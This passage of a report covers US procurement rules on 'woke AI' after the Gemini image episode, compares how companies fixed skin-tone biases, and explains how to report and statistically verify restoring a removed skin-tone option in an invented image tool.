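Michigan Public (2025) reported that opposition to "woke AI" went from a conservative cause to government policy. Complaints about chatbots grew after the Gemini pictures, and two of President Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, made preventing similar episodes a focus. Trump signed an executive order on the issue on 23 July 2025.

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* doesn't name Google, but it describes a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings, which is plainly Gemini. It then mentions "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. Fox Business had reported a very similar complaint about Gemini, so both examples may well come from the same product.

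The order also differs from Google's account on the cause of these errors. According to the order, the developers had trained the model to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Raghavan said the model was meant to show a range of people for open prompts, but also did so for prompts where that was wrong. The pictures alone can't show which explanation is right, but a decision to give up accuracy is hard to reconcile with Google's stated rule that prompts with a historical setting should get accurate pictures.

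Gizmodo criticised the order for leaving out the biases against people of colour that many models show. One of the order's two principles forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to vary people's race might break that rule, but a model that draws almost no Black people because of its training pictures probably wouldn't, since nobody intended that result. The other principle, truth-seeking, requires accuracy only in answers to requests for factual information or analysis, so it would hardly cover a request for "a doctor".

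The order opens by discussing images, but its main requirements apply to large language models that federal agencies buy. It defines large language models as those that produce "natural-language responses". It leaves image generators to later guidance and doesn't cover private customers.

### What the procurement rules require now

Four documents were in effect in early December 2026.

| Document | In effect | What it does about image generators |
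|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Since July 2025 | Leaves them to guidance |
| Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Since December 2025 | Agencies use it for their paperwork "where practicable" |
| General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause | Since 19 October 2026 | Covers products in which a language model is a material feature |
| Pentagon memo | Since 20 October 2026 | Gives contract templates for language models |

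The order gave OMB, the White House budget office, 120 days to write guidance, and OMB took 141. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must also let their staff report outputs that break the principles. Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless OMB's director extends it.

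Agencies must at least ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a model card, some help for users and a way to send complaints. They may also ask for more, including the hidden instructions a company gives its model, the kinds of output it filters, and the results of its bias tests. Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for looking too lightly at existing contracts. Vought's wording supports both criticisms, because bias results are optional, the seller runs the tests, and agencies need to change old contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending one.

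The boundary is awkward for chatbots that make pictures. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot that rewrites each request and passes it to an image generator. The chatbot is a language model, so the rules cover it. If it turns "a pope" into "a South Asian woman as pope", that text is arguably an output that breaks the principles, and the agency can ask to see the instructions behind it. If the agency buys only the image generator, the guidance just helps it decide which documents to request. The same wrong picture could therefore lead to a contract dispute if the agency bought the chatbot, but only an informal query if it bought the image generator alone.

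The GSA, which buys technology for much of the government, has since softened its wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, had mostly disappeared from the agency's clause after companies objected. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. The government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

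Under Trump's order, a seller that broke the principles and didn't fix the problem would pay the cost of removing its system. The GSA's clause caps that cost at 25 percent of the affected order. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking still has to follow, so the wording may change again.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the official John Tenaglia wrote a memo calling compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplying templates for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles". Pentagon components can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may now face two differently worded requirements from the same order.

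None of these rules sets a standard for skin tone, such as a required share of pictures or a limit on refusals. They could make it harder for companies to hide prompt rewriting from government buyers, but they don't give members of the public a right to an explanation when Gemini or ChatGPT produces the wrong picture.

### Comparing the companies' responses

Reface's repair of Restyle, the photo feature that lightened people's skin, makes a useful comparison with Google's and Meta's.

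| | Gemini | Meta's generator | Restyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Users on X | A journalist | The company, then users |
| What the company disclosed | Two faults, without figures | Apparently nothing | A cause and sample pictures |
| What it withdrew | All pictures of people | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |
| Time until improvement | About six months for subscribers, a year for free users | A week, for some prompts | A few weeks |
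| Could outsiders confirm it? | Only in part | Only in part | Only from chosen examples |

Google disclosed more than Meta and took much longer. Its pause stopped the bad pictures at once, but also took the feature away from people who wanted ordinary pictures of people. Meta's users could apparently keep using its tool, and kept getting some wrong pictures of couples. Leaving a tool running and warning users seems reasonable when a fault affects a few kinds of prompt. Google had a stronger case for a pause, since its fault could appear in almost any historical picture and Google evidently didn't know which prompts would trigger it.

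Outsiders had trouble confirming the repairs because they couldn't go back to the old versions, as people who run Stable Diffusion themselves can. Gemini's users had only screenshots from February 2024, with no count of failures, and by August Google had both replaced the model and changed the product around it. If Gemini now depicts a pope accurately, the reason could be the new model, the new tuning or a special rule about popes.

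Google may have written a special rule for the famous prompts, since a company under pressure has a strong incentive to fix those first. A tester should therefore include historical prompts that never went viral, such as Norwegian fishermen in the 1890s or a court in Tang-dynasty China, and matched requests that name different races. Open prompts such as "a doctor" are also needed, because Google could have fixed the historical errors by no longer varying the people in its images.

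## Reporting a removed option and confirming that it is back

A user who finds dark skin tones missing from a menu has to persuade someone to restore them, then check that the fix worked. Both are easier if the user has saved pictures, settings and screenshots from before the change.

### What to put in the report

Here is a short report about PortraitDesk, an invented interface to Stable Diffusion that people install on their own computers.

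> The Skin Tone menu in PortraitDesk 3.2 is missing "dark brown" and "deep brown". Version 3.1 had six entries: fair, light, medium, tan, dark brown and deep brown. I updated from 3.1 to 3.2 on Windows 11 on 14 November, and the two entries are still missing after a clean installation in a new folder. The menu is under New Portrait. Both versions use the checkpoint photoreal-5, the Plain preset, 30 steps, a guidance scale of 5 and no extensions. In 3.1, "a photo of a teacher" with "deep brown" selected gave very dark skin (Monk 8 to 10) in 88 of 100 pictures, using seeds 1 to 100. In 3.2, adding "deep brown skin" to the same prompt gives it in 61 of 100. The attached folder has screenshots of both menus, all 200 pictures and the ratings. Hillside School makes staff profile pictures with PortraitDesk, and three teachers no longer have a matching tone. The changelog doesn't mention the menu,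 and I don't know whether the removal was deliberate or whether the Mac version has the same gap.

A programmer can use the exact labels to search the code for the change that deleted them. The 61 pictures show that, in this example, typing a request works much less often than the menu did. This matters because maintainers are likely to object that users can simply type what they want.

Reports about hosted services, which run on a company's own computers, need some other details. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that one model may run in many products, so they need to know its version, where the user is, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details, so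 the user has to put them in the description, along with the date and the type of account.

Pictures are easier to judge side by side. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people spent three weeks looking for harmful output from Stable Diffusion with a tool for comparing images this way. Developers at AI companies who read their reports thought they could act on them. In an earlier trial with 11 people, one participant typed "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see what changed. Participants also found more to comment on when a prompt involved a place or job they knew. A report on missing skin tones should therefore include a few words from someone whose matching option was removed, if that person is willing.

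Some forms also have a field for severity, which is hard to rate for representational harm. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended rating harm to individuals separately from harm to society, because a fault that looks minor for each user can be serious across a population. A missing menu entry may well be such a fault.

Admitting what is unknown shouldn't count against a report. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 cases and concluded that some uncertainty, including about causes and the extent of harm, is unavoidable. If the user guesses that the company removed the tones on purpose and the cause turns out to be a bug, the maintainers have reason to doubt the rest of the report.

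### Where to send it

The project or company that makes the tool can restore the option for its users. The other routes create a public record or put pressure on those who can restore it.

| Route | Who can submit | Who checks it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's issue tracker | Anyone with an account on the site | Maintainers and other users, in public | The code |
| Company's feedback form | Usually any user | Company staff, in private | The service, for everyone |
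| AI Incident Database | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Editors, who don't rule on whether the claim is true | The public record |
| OECD's incident monitor | Nobody yet | Language models, which classify news reports | The evidence available to policymakers |
| Journalists | Anyone | Reporters and editors, with varying care | Public pressure on the company |

An issue tracker is the best place to start for open-source software. *Bug Report*, the form for AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, requires steps to reproduce the problem, a description of what should have happened, and the program's log. The maintainers also want a system-information file and close reports that lack one. *update bug report template to include sysinfo* replaced many of the form's separate questions with this file. Users should check the file for personal information before uploading it.

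The checklist on the web UI's form tells users to disable all third-party extensions and see whether the problem remains. If an extension supplied the skin-tone menu, this test can't explain the missing entries, because disabling the extension removes the whole menu. A report about that menu belongs in the extension's own issue tracker.

A company's reporting form may have no suitable category. Longpre and colleagues list OpenAI's "Report Content" form as covering safety incidents, with no provision for anonymity or public disclosure. A user reporting a missing menu entry has no offensive picture to flag, and may have to choose "other" or write to customer support. Programs that pay for reports of security flaws are rarely better, because many of them exclude bias. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, so it helps to keep a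 dated copy.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm in which an AI system played a part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for its editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it helped cause the event, whether harm or a near miss followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. A deleted menu entry could fail on two of them. The guide counts interfaces as part of an AI system, but deleting a label is ordinary programming, and editors normally exclude product criticism and inconvenience. They might file the complaint as an "issue", the category for potential harm without a qualifying event. The Nigerian-Australian model's complaint about a menswear campaign looks like a stronger candidate because it concerns an identifiable person and a published picture.

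The AI Incident Database's submission form has a field for the source's web address, so the user normally needs a public source to link to. The editors prefer official documents and independent reporting, but they may accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence. A "variant", which is a case with the same system, causes and harms as one already in the database, doesn't need to have appeared anywhere else first, according to the page for *Incident 314*, which concerns celebrity deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion. If the developer later restores the option, editors can add the repair to the record as a response.

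The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its cases come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. A third writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't verify the articles.

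The monitor gathers articles for about four days after an event and writes the summary when it adds the case. If a company restores the missing skin tones a month later, the entry will probably still describe them as missing, and news of the repair may appear as a separate event.

The OECD is developing a form for direct submissions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the 29 items it should cover, of which seven are mandatory. The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the problem are optional, but a report about a removed option is of little use without them.

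Journalists can reach people who ignore a feedback form. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts reports by journalists, watchdogs and the public as "citizen reporting", and found only two organisations that actively collected AI incidents this way. Press attention can work quickly, as it seems to have done with Meta's image generator. A user who supplies the exact prompts and the number of failures, as well as the worst picture, makes the test easier for other newsrooms to repeat. For now, the OECD's monitor includes only incidents that the press has covered.

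It makes sense to contact the maintainers or the company first and allow a week or two for a reply, unless the tool is harming people in the meantime. Users can send one report to several organisations through FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built. It has six required fields, and users can also download the finished report.

### Putting the option back

In a hosted service, the company changes one system for everyone, so users have nothing to install, but the company can remove the option again without telling them. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version of a hosted system they are using, and that a fault may be impossible to reproduce after the repair. Users will therefore need the pictures they saved before the repair.

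A company may also restore an option for some users first, as Google did when it let Gemini subscribers generate pictures of people again, so one user's screenshot can't show that everyone has the menu back. Checking from several accounts, including a free one, and from more than one country gives better evidence. Menus in other companies' products built on the same model need separate checks.

With open-source software, anyone can restore a deleted option in their own copy. If the deletion was commit 4f2a91c (an invented code), this command creates a new commit that undoes it:

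`git revert 4f2a91c`

If the original commit also made useful changes, the programmer can copy back only the deleted lines. If someone has since edited the same part of the file, Git may stop until the programmer resolves the conflict. The programmer can then propose the repair to the main project. SemanticDiff lists proposals to the web UI from seven people between 4 August and 6 September 2026, so contributors don't have to belong to a small group of insiders. If the maintainers refuse the change, the programmer can publish a fork that includes the option.

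Old copies also exist outside the original project. For example, a Chinese university's mirror of the web UI still shows the lines that AUTOMATIC1111 deleted from the bug-report form, and it would preserve a deleted skin-tone menu too.

Old versions lack later security fixes, though, and an update can remove the option again. Under the installation instructions for the AUTOMATIC1111 web UI, as they appear in one user's public copy, some Windows users unpack an early release, v1.0.0-pre, and then run an update script. Someone who wanted an option from an old version would have to skip the update or install that version separately.

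A fix to the main project doesn't reach a fork until the fork's owner merges it, so a report that "the option is back" needs to give the name of the copy and its version number.

### Testing the restored option

Suppose PortraitDesk 3.3 brings back "dark brown" and "deep brown", but the maintainers have rewritten the text behind each entry. The pictures will differ from those made in 3.1, even with the same checkpoint and seeds, so the tester has to count how many show the requested skin tone. If the maintainers had restored the original text and changed nothing else, the pictures should be nearly the same, and comparing a dozen pairs would be enough.

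The tester repeats the original run in 3.3, using "a photo of a teacher", "deep brown" and 100 pictures. Raters see the old and new pictures in mixed order without knowing which version made them. They find the requested tone in 85 of the 100 new pictures, compared with 88 of the 100 old ones. The fall is 3 points, and its 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100)

or about 9.5 points. The interval for the fall therefore runs from about −6 to +12 points, where a negative fall is an improvement. The restored option may be slightly better than the old one or considerably worse. It would be wrong to announce that it works as well as before just because the difference isn't statistically significant, since the test can't exclude a real loss.

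About 350 pictures per version bring the margin down to 5 points. If the shares stayed at 88 and 85 percent, the interval would run from about −2 to +8. The maintainers should decide how large a loss they will accept before seeing the results. The restored option would pass if they allowed a fall of up to 10 points, because the whole interval is below 10, but not if they allowed only 5.

A perfect repair can fail a test with a strict limit. If both versions really gave the requested tone 88 percent of the time, a test with 350 pictures from each and a 5-point limit would pass only about half the time. Raising the pass rate to 80 percent would take about 660 pictures per version.

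Using the same seeds in both versions can narrow the interval without extra pictures. Suppose that, of the first 100 seeds, 84 gave the requested tone in both versions, 4 only in 3.1, 1 only in 3.3 and 11 in neither. The totals are still 88 and 85, but an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from about −1 to +7 points. The interval narrows less when more seeds change in each direction, and this method doesn't work on a hosted service with no seed setting.

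The tester should also run other prompts, and try "dark brown" and the four entries that never disappeared.

The default needs its own check because repairing the menu can change what people get when they don't open it. In 3.1, 32 of 400 pictures made without opening the menu showed dark skin. In 3.3, which restored the "deep brown" option, only 12 of 400 do, a fall of 5 percentage points with an interval of about 2 to 8. The tester then notices that the new menu opens with "medium" selected, whereas the old one opened with nothing selected.

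A regression test, which a project reruns to catch old faults that return, can protect the repair in later releases. The simplest version compares the menu with a stored list of its six entries and checks that nothing is selected when the menu opens. The test takes less than a second, so it can run on every proposed change. A programmer who deletes "deep brown" would then have to edit the stored list as well, which makes an accidental deletion unlikely and leaves a clear record of a deliberate one.

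That test can't detect a new checkpoint that draws "deep brown" badly. Before each release, the maintainers could also generate 50 pictures for the entry with new seeds and, if 38 or fewer show the right tone, investigate. If the true rate were still 88 percent, this check would raise a false alarm in about 1 release in 70. It would detect a fall to 60 percent about 99 times in 100, but a fall to 78 percent only about 42 times in 100, so the maintainers should repeat the larger comparison whenever they change the default checkpoint.
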